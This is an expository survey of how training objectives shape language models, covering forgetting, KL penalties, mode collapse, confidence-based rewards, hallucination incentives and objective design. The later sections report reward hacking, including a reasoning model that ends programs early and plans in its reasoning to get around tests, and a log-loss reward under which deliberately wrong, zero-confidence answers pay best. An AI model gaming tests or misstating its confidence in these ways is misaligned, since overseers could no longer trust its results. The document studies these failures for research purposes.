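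Fully on-policy data may not be necessary to limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Generating answers only once, from the starting model, was not enough.

That last result is hard to reconcile with Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation. The starting model's correct answers are samples from the filtered model, which is the fully correct distribution closest to the starting model, so training on them should cause very little forgetting. In one case, however, a small Llama model lost 35 percentage points on other tasks. A likely reason is that Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per prompt, and the network fitted those particular answers instead of the distribution they were drawn from. The trained model had moved far from the starting model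 in KL divergence.

Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across their small models. Of the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the one with the larger divergence sometimes caused less forgetting. KL divergence on the new task is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not reliably rank methods by how much forgetting they cause.

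### Why the usual intuition about KL fails

The usual description of the two KL directions predicts the opposite result. Forward KL spreads probability over everything in the target, so supervised fine-tuning should preserve old behaviour, while training with reverse KL should shift probability away from it to a new peak.

Chen and colleagues compared forgetting under forward and reverse KL, using a target with an old peak for existing abilities and a new peak for the new task. They trained until the model's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model was a single Gaussian, forward KL preserved slightly more of the old peak, as expected, with overlap falling by 0.64 compared with 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had two peaks, one already close to the old target peak and one free to move, forward KL reduced the old overlap by 0.12, while reverse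 KL left the old peak largely intact and moved only the free one. The second case is probably more realistic, because a language model can produce many kinds of answer. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new peak was far from anything the model already produced.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) proved a version of this result in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. Suppose the two peaks do not overlap and the model gives the old one a total probability of w. If the training data contain only new examples, the forward KL includes the term −log(1 − w), which is lowest at w = 0. Minimizing forward KL therefore removes the old peak completely, even if the model initially represents both peaks perfectly. Minimizing reverse KL keeps the old peak at whatever share it has in the target.

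Reverse KL has an advantage unrelated to its direction in this comparison, because its target includes the old behaviour and the supervised data do not. If old examples make up a share λ of the supervised data, forward KL keeps the old peak with probability mass λ. A developer who still has suitable old data can therefore reduce forgetting without switching to reinforcement learning.

The peaks also leave out the important fact that a language model's old and new tasks usually involve different prompts. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in a linear model. In its example, "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to the question 2 + 2. If a teacher prefers one of these styles, supervised fine-tuning copies the preference, while a reward for correctness treats all three alike.

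Training a model to copy a style on one task can cause errors on another because the model's scores depend on features that the two tasks' prompts share. If training raises the score of one style of "yes" whenever certain features are present, that "yes" may outscore "no" on an old prompt where "no" is correct. Liang and colleagues prove that supervised fine-tuning can cause such errors on a task the model previously performed perfectly, even when every example answer is correct, while reinforcement learning causes none. The proof assumes exact average gradients, a starting model with no preferred style, and a teacher whose style preference is stronger for one of the two meanings, "yes" or "no". It identifies a possible cause of forgetting but does not show how much that cause contributes to forgetting in large models.

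### How reward training reduces diversity

*Pass@1* is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and the second never. Its pass@1 has risen to 47.5%, but its pass@16 has fallen to 50%. Pass@k falls on problems where the model now consistently uses a wrong approach, but always giving the same answer does not lower pass@k if that answer is correct.

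Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show how maximising expected reward concentrates probability. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax function. Under gradient ascent in very small steps, the ratio between the probabilities of answers i and j changes at the rate

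d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

where a is an answer's reward minus the current average. In the three-answer example, a is 0.1 for both correct answers at the start. The rate is therefore 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03, and the more common answer pulls ahead although both earn the same reward. By the time the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 1%, those of the correct answers are about 79% and 20%, compared with 66% and 33% at the penalised optimum. The drift then slows, because a approaches zero as the wrong answer disappears.

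Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1 ends at the fully correct distribution closest to the starting model. Their theorem does not contradict the example, because their proof treats training as repeated complete steps, each of which discards the wrong answers and refits the model to the rest. In the example, one such step gives exactly 67% and 33%. Small gradient steps on the scores lead to a different distribution, which is another case of implicit bias.

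If the objective includes a KL penalty, π* gives every answer a fixed positive probability, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling collapse inevitable under expected reward, whatever the regularisation. To prevent collapse, they divide each reward by the current probability of its answer, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. On a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO converged on one region, while the modified version covered all four. In the three-answer example, the modification would give the correct answers 50% each. This discards the starting model's 2-to-1 preference, which is a loss if that preference reflected quality.

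Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths through a graph and found that the diversity of its paths kept falling after accuracy on the training problems had reached 100%. When every correct path earns a reward of 1 and the average reward is not subtracted, each sampled path becomes more likely simply because the model sampled it. These random changes cancel out on average, but they accumulate in any single run. A KL penalty preserved diversity but sometimes reduced accuracy.

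A KL penalty with a small β can also fail when the model is misspecified. Dymetman's example uses sequences of three tokens, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are correct. The model generates each token based only on the one before it, so it cannot use the first token when generating the third. It can still produce correct sequences by repeating one token. At β = 0.5, the most common sequence had a probability of 37%. At β = 0.2, the sequences 000, 111 and 222 had a combined probability of 97%, and at β = 0.1, 000 alone had 97%.

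The difference in J between any two models equals the difference in their accuracy minus β times the difference in their KL divergence from the starting model. When β is small enough, even a slight gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety, which explains the collapse. Dymetman points out that models in the same class can come much closer to the filtered model. However, the best of them by forward KL is correct only 39% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the collapsed model. The collapsed model is therefore the better choice for someone who needs one correct sequence, but not for someone who needs many different ones.

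### Which divergence should the penalty use?

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), discourages the fine-tuned model π from giving answers that the starting model π₀ would rarely give. It does little to stop π from losing answers that π₀ gave often. The forward-KL penalty, KL(π₀ ‖ π), reverses the arguments and is large when π rarely gives those answers.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report better results with the forward penalty in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write database queries using the Bird collection, then tested it on Bird, on a different collection of queries (Spider) and on mathematics. Pass@1 here is the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer, and the mathematics column averages pass@k over six tests, with k between 8 and 64. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric alternative to KL.

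| Training | Bird, pass@1 | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Forward and reverse KL penalties performed almost equally on Bird, but the forward penalty did better on the other tasks, where it prevented much of the forgetting. It also did better in training on mathematics, where a Qwen model had an average pass@k of 70.4% with forward KL and 68.0% with reverse KL.

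Besides changing the direction of the divergence in these experiments, Li and colleagues applied the forward penalty only to problems that the starting model already solved in at least six of eight attempts (seven of eight for Qwen), and used only correct answers. When they applied the Jensen–Shannon penalty to all problems, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, but pass@1 fell to 57.4%, below GRPO. Part of the method's success therefore comes from applying the penalty selectively.

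Yao and colleagues obtained the opposite result in 2026. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics and compared the two directions on pass@16:

| Test | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.6% | 84.8% |
| AIME24 | 22.3% | 32.2% |
| AIME25 | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| AMC23 | 70.6% | 79.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1% | 58.6% |
| MinervaMath | 46.4% | 48.0% |

Reverse KL did better on five of the six tests. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept the model's answers more random than is useful for mathematics. But the result is sensitive to details. When they subtracted a rough estimate of the expected penalty during training, forward KL did better on MATH500 (75.2% to 68.3%) and reverse KL did better on AIME25.

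The studies also used "forward KL" for different procedures. Li and colleagues sampled answers from the starting model in advance and kept training on them, so the training data continued to include answers the model might otherwise have stopped giving. Yao and colleagues estimated the divergence from the current model's answers. Once the model stops giving an answer, it no longer appears in the sample, and the estimate cannot restore it. Training on saved answers from the starting model is therefore the more promising way to preserve old abilities. The evidence on mathematics alone does not consistently favour either direction of KL.

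A third method is based on forward KL but doesn't use it as the loss. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, add a term to GRPO that moves the model's relative preferences within each group of sampled answers towards proportions based on exp(r/α), where r is the reward and α is a fixed setting. They use squared error for this term because it trains more stably. On hard optimisation problems such as finding short routes, the method scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. The gain supports rewarding several good answers at once, but it is little evidence about the effect of KL direction.

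### Proper scores as rewards

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one does not depend on how confident the model says it is. To change this, designers can ask the model to state a probability q that its answer is correct, and subtract the Brier score from the reward. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward becomes

c − (q − c)²

If the answer is correct with probability p and the model reports probability q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

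This reward is related to the scoring rule for abstention, under which a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and "I don't know" earns nothing. Suppose a model answers whenever q is above τ, and τ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its average score is q − q²/2 if the answer is correct and −q²/2 if it is wrong, which is half the reward above. The Brier reward therefore trains a model for all thresholds at once.

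Other proper scores can have side effects. With log loss in place of the Brier score, an honest model that is right with probability p has an expected reward of

p + p · log p + (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

At p = 0.2, the expected reward is −0.30. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence gets a higher reward, 0. This strategy is better than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Giving log loss a smaller weight narrows the range of p where the strategy is better but never eliminates it. The Brier reward avoids the problem because its expected value, p², is never negative.

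In abstention experiments by Terven and colleagues, training with penalties for wrong answers led to better scores than rewarding correctness alone, which is some evidence that such incentives matter in practice. But the rewards used thresholds and did not require the model to state a probability, so the experiments do not show how well a Brier reward would work. A KL penalty would also weaken the incentive for honesty, because it pulls the stated probabilities towards those the starting model would have given.

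## Training objective, evaluation metric and intended purpose

A model can succeed by three standards: the objective that training optimises, the metric people use to judge the finished model, and the purpose it is meant to serve. Suppose a railway fits a constant forecast to five trains that were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 minutes late. It trains with squared error, judges forecasts by how many come within five minutes of the truth, and wants passengers to know whether they will catch their connections. A forecast of 10 minutes minimises squared error but is not within five minutes of any train's actual delay. A forecast of 3 minutes is within five minutes of the delay for four trains. Passengers on the train that was 40 minutes late could not have learned from either forecast how late they would be for their connections.

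### Models with equal loss

A training loss is an average, so it is a poor measure of performance on any small part of the data. If mathematics makes up 1% of a model's training text, cutting the loss on mathematics by 0.1 lowers the average by only 0.001. The metric may also measure something that the objective does not include. For example, reinforcement learning can raise the chance that a single answer is correct while lowering the chance that at least one of sixteen answers is correct.

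D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This goes further than equal training loss, because even a fresh test set of the usual kind cannot tell the models apart. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and changed nothing between runs except the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from about 300 million images. They then tested all the networks on corrupted photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets:

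| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy on pixelated images had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the best and worst of 50 networks would typically differ by about ten points. ImageNet accuracy barely predicted which networks would do well on corrupted images. Two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images and on 51% of ObjectNet images.

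D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which a shortcut improves predictions on the training distribution. They cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Using the ink improves the predictions of any network trained on such photographs, so retraining would not help. Underspecified networks fail in different ways from one run to the next, so some of them may be fine, but the usual test cannot identify which. Among ten networks for diagnosing eye disease, for instance, accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

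Larger models do not reliably remove the problem. BiT varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated images but more on images with changed contrast. For language models, *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the next-token probabilities of larger models trained with different seeds grew more alike late in training, while those of small models never did. But agreement was weaker on rare words than on common ones.

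### Equal pretraining loss, unequal results

Models trained with different random seeds differ by chance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, instead tried to choose deliberately among language models with the same pretraining loss. Pretraining data come from many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and training minimises the average loss across them. A model can reach a given average by compromising between sources whose best parameters are far apart, or by being close to the best parameters for every source.

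A model with one parameter, θ, shows why this might matter. Each source has the loss ½(θ − m)² + c, where m is the best value of θ for that source and c is the lowest possible loss on it. In one region of the parameter space, m is −1 or +1 with equal probability and c is 0. In another, m is the same for every source and c is 0.25. After training on two random sources, the expected training loss is 0.25 in both regions. On a new source, the expected loss is 0.75 in the first region and still 0.25 in the second.

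Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for quadratic losses. In their formula, the gap is inversely proportional to the number of sources, so with the 50 or more they describe as typical, it would be small unless the best parameters lay very far apart. Their method, Nexus, trains a copy of the model with small steps on successive batches and uses the copy's total movement as the update to the original. This favours parameters at which different sources pull the model in similar directions.

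They compared Nexus with the optimiser AdamW on models with 3 billion parameters, under two schedules for reducing the step size during training:

| | AdamW, first schedule | Nexus, first schedule | AdamW, cosine schedule | Nexus, cosine schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss on held-out text | 1.606 | 1.602 | 1.526 | 1.528 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 44% | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 32% | 40% | 32% | 41% |
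| Programming (HumanEval) | 43% | 47% | 56% | 54% |
| Average accuracy on eight tests | 37.1% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Average loss on eight tests | 1.633 | 1.601 | 1.572 | 1.541 |

The 15-point gain on GSM8K is the most striking result but the least dependable, since it disappeared under the cosine schedule. The scores on the mathematics and programming tests are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per test. If so, chance could easily move a score by five points. The test loss in the last row is better evidence, because it fell by about 0.03 under both schedules.

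The difference in pretraining loss is too small to explain the gain. Muon, another optimiser, lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 in the same setting and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points. At that rate, Nexus's reduction of 0.004 would raise accuracy by about 0.3 points, but Nexus gained 3.2. However, AdamW and Muon had almost the same loss on the tests whenever their pretraining losses were equal. Equal pretraining loss therefore often does mean equal usefulness, and the clear exception came from a method designed to separate the two.

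Weight decay can separate them as well. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned each one on six reasoning datasets. In four of five cases, the setting with the lowest pretraining loss was not the one with the best results after fine-tuning:

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for pretraining loss | Best weight decay for results after fine-tuning |
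|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Lower loss can even accompany worse results within a single run. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes a model of brain signals whose pretraining loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079 between passes 29 and 49, while its score after fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. Small differences in loss may also mean nothing for task accuracy. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compares two language models with 130 million parameters each. The model whose loss was lower by 0.017 averaged 41.7% accuracy on seven tasks, while the other averaged 42.0%. Models of this size score close to chance on several of those tasks, so the tests could hardly have detected an advantage from the lower loss.

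### Grading that rewards guessing

A metric can also favour behaviour that users do not want. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-weight model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that such *hallucinations*, plausible but false statements, persist partly because of how benchmarks grade answers.

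Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is the abstention rule with a threshold of zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose two models both answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one abstains, while the other guesses and gets four right. The model that guesses scores 64 with 36 false answers, while the model that abstains scores 60 with none.

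Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. This is the earlier abstention rule with every score divided by 1 − t. The two models would then score as follows:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 28 |
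| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −260 |

(For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold matters because a model can then adapt to it. If the threshold is hidden, the size of the penalty determines whether a model that often abstains outscores one that guesses more.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods. The paper proposes changing the existing benchmarks instead of adding new ones for hallucination, because a model that abstains when unsure would do well on a new test but score lower on the nine others than if it guessed.

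The 2025 rebuttal *Incentives or Ontology?* argues that better grading cannot solve the problem because a language model has no way to detect when its answer lacks a factual basis. On this view, the model cannot tell when to abstain, and any abstention is one more pattern learned from text. The evidence contradicts the strong form of this claim. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. The selector that Terven and colleagues trained also helped on one set of questions but not on a second, so the ability to judge when to abstain may be real but transfer poorly.

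Another objection is that a benchmark only measures a finished model. In a web article with the same title as the 2025 paper, OpenAI, where Kalai works, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but says they encourage guessing. Evaluations can do this when developers use scores to choose which version of a model to release, or turn a benchmark's questions into training rewards.

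Changing the grading would also leave in place the errors that come from pretraining. If nothing in the text predicts a person's birthday, log loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability over all possible dates, and a date drawn from that distribution is almost always wrong. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes. Penalties for wrong answers can teach a model to withhold such guesses, but the model still won't know the dates.

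Benchmarks have changed little since. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the argument in *Nature* in April 2026, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. That September, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four benchmarks and found that none rewarded abstention. Some newer tests do measure reliability. AA-Omniscience reports a hallucination rate as well as accuracy. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The comparison needs this minimum because a model could reach a rate of zero by never answering. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the exam, launched in November 2026, has 544 prompts and checks whether models answer simple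 questions correctly every time. It penalises inconsistency, which is a different fault from guessing. Both tests are additions to existing benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues considered adding tests an insufficient remedy.

### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

A training objective can fail its purpose even if nobody uses a misleading metric. In *reward hacking*, the reward does not match the designers' aim, and a model earns a high score by doing something they did not want. In 2016, OpenAI described a program it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its scores were on average about 20% higher than those of human players, although it did not finish the race.

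In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is correct, but the training situations do not determine what a model should do in new ones. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the trained model often ran past it to the end of the level. Going to the right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, just as position and shape predicted the label equally well for the network that learned to tell stars from moons.

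The two failures need different remedies. The boat earned the highest reward for the unwanted behaviour, so more training would have reinforced it. The designers had to change the reward. The CoinRun program earned nothing when it missed the coin, so the same reward would have corrected it if the coin had been in other places in some training levels.

Language models provide examples of both, though the second is less certain. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model trained on programming tasks had learned to pass the tests without solving the problems, for instance by ending the program before all the tests had run. Rewards based on people's impressions may lead to a subtler version of this problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that rewarding long and confident answers over accurate ones will shift a model towards detailed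 fabrications.

The closest parallel to CoinRun comes from mathematics training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* discusses a result by Yin and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, led a model to hallucinate more when using software tools. A response earned a reward only if it contained the right number. This is reasonable when every problem has an answer, but it gave the model no reason to learn when to decline. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* suggests that the habit of always producing something carried over to tasks in which declining was correct. The result does not by itself rule out that training on one narrow task damaged other abilities, as fine-tuning often does.

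### Does a model pursue its objective?

People often describe a trained model as trying to maximise its reward. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that this misdescribes what training does. In a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the reward multiplies the change to the parameters:

change in θ = η · r · ∇ log π(y)

Here η is the step size, r the reward and π(y) the probability that the model gave to its own answer y. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces that answer. It is not an input to the model, and the finished model usually runs without any reward. On this view, the objective selects models roughly as evolution selects animals. Animals that ate sugar may have had more descendants, but an animal can eat sugar without aiming to have descendants.

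The opposing argument is that selecting a model by its score on an objective can produce a model that pursues that objective. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that training may produce a model that itself searches for actions that score well by some internal standard. That standard could match the training objective or merely agree with it on the training data. In the programming case, Baker and colleagues found the model planning in its written reasoning to get around the tests, which gives the argument some support. A model that can represent how its work will be graded has a general way to earn rewards, and training will tend to favour it over a model with a separate habit for each task.

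Behaviour in training cannot show whether a model pursues its score or has only acquired habits, since it should earn high rewards there either way. If it pursues its score, telling it that the tests now check something else should change what it does, whereas habits should persist. By this standard, the birthday guesses look more like a habit. The model guesses even when the user asks for a date only if the model knows it, although a wrong date then earns no points. Kalai and colleagues write that language models are always in "test-taking" mode, which could be true even if training has only selected for habits.

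Whether a model pursues its reward or only acquires habits may differ between models, and between tasks for the same model. Developers who assume that models pursue reward will expect a better reward to be enough, but CoinRun shows that a model trained on a good reward may have learned something else. If they assume instead that models acquire only habits, they may overlook one that adapts its behaviour to the grader.

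### Writing the choice down

Enni and Assent ask a question about each of eight design choices, and recommend that developers record their answers and reasons. The record of the purpose should cover the data the model will work with, the task, why anyone needs a model for it, and where people will use it. "Detecting objects in images" is too vague to guide later choices, but finding unusual water consumption in one supermarket chain to detect faults is specific enough. For the objective, developers should record how it weighs errors and constraints, and any compromise they made to simplify optimisation. For the evaluation, they should justify the metric and the test data by how people will use the model, instead of carrying both over from an earlier project.

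For the railway, the three records might look like this:

| Choice | Record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Warn passengers who have 15 minutes to change trains that they may miss the connection |
| Objective | Log loss on the probability of a delay over 15 minutes, because the cost of a missed connection varies between passengers |
| Evaluation | Missed connections without a warning and warnings without a missed connection, counted separately on next winter's trains |

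Enni and Assent compare such a record to the preregistration of an experiment. Because the record states in advance how the model should behave, it helps to tell a fault in the program from a fault in the design. It can also expose a wrong assumption. Developers expected convolutional networks to recognise objects by increasingly complex shapes, but experiments showed that networks trained on ImageNet relied heavily on texture. The proposal is untested, since its only full example is an imaginary system.

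A separate argument supports fixing the loss before comparing models. Tyralis and Papacharalampous note that when outcomes are skewed, a model trained to predict medians will score better than one trained to predict means under absolute error, and worse under squared error. Someone who chooses the loss afterwards can therefore choose which model ranks first, as in Gneiting's simulation.

Even checking a single model requires choosing which quantity it should predict. Tyralis and Papacharalampous describe tests of whether forecasts match their intended quantity. Forecasts of a median pass if about half of the outcomes lie above them, and forecasts of a mean pass if their errors average zero. For the five trains, a forecast of 3 minutes passes the first test and a forecast of 10 minutes passes the second. Each forecast is adequate for its own quantity, so ranking them requires a stated loss.

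A loss announced early can still be the wrong one. The nine right-or-wrong benchmarks had fixed scoring rules that favour guessing. A single score fixed in advance also would not have revealed the differences between D'Amour and colleagues' networks. They recommend separate *stress tests* for any behaviour that matters in use but that ordinary held-out data do not check, such as accuracy on a new type of camera. Developers can also specify these tests in advance, along with the result that would stop them from releasing the model.
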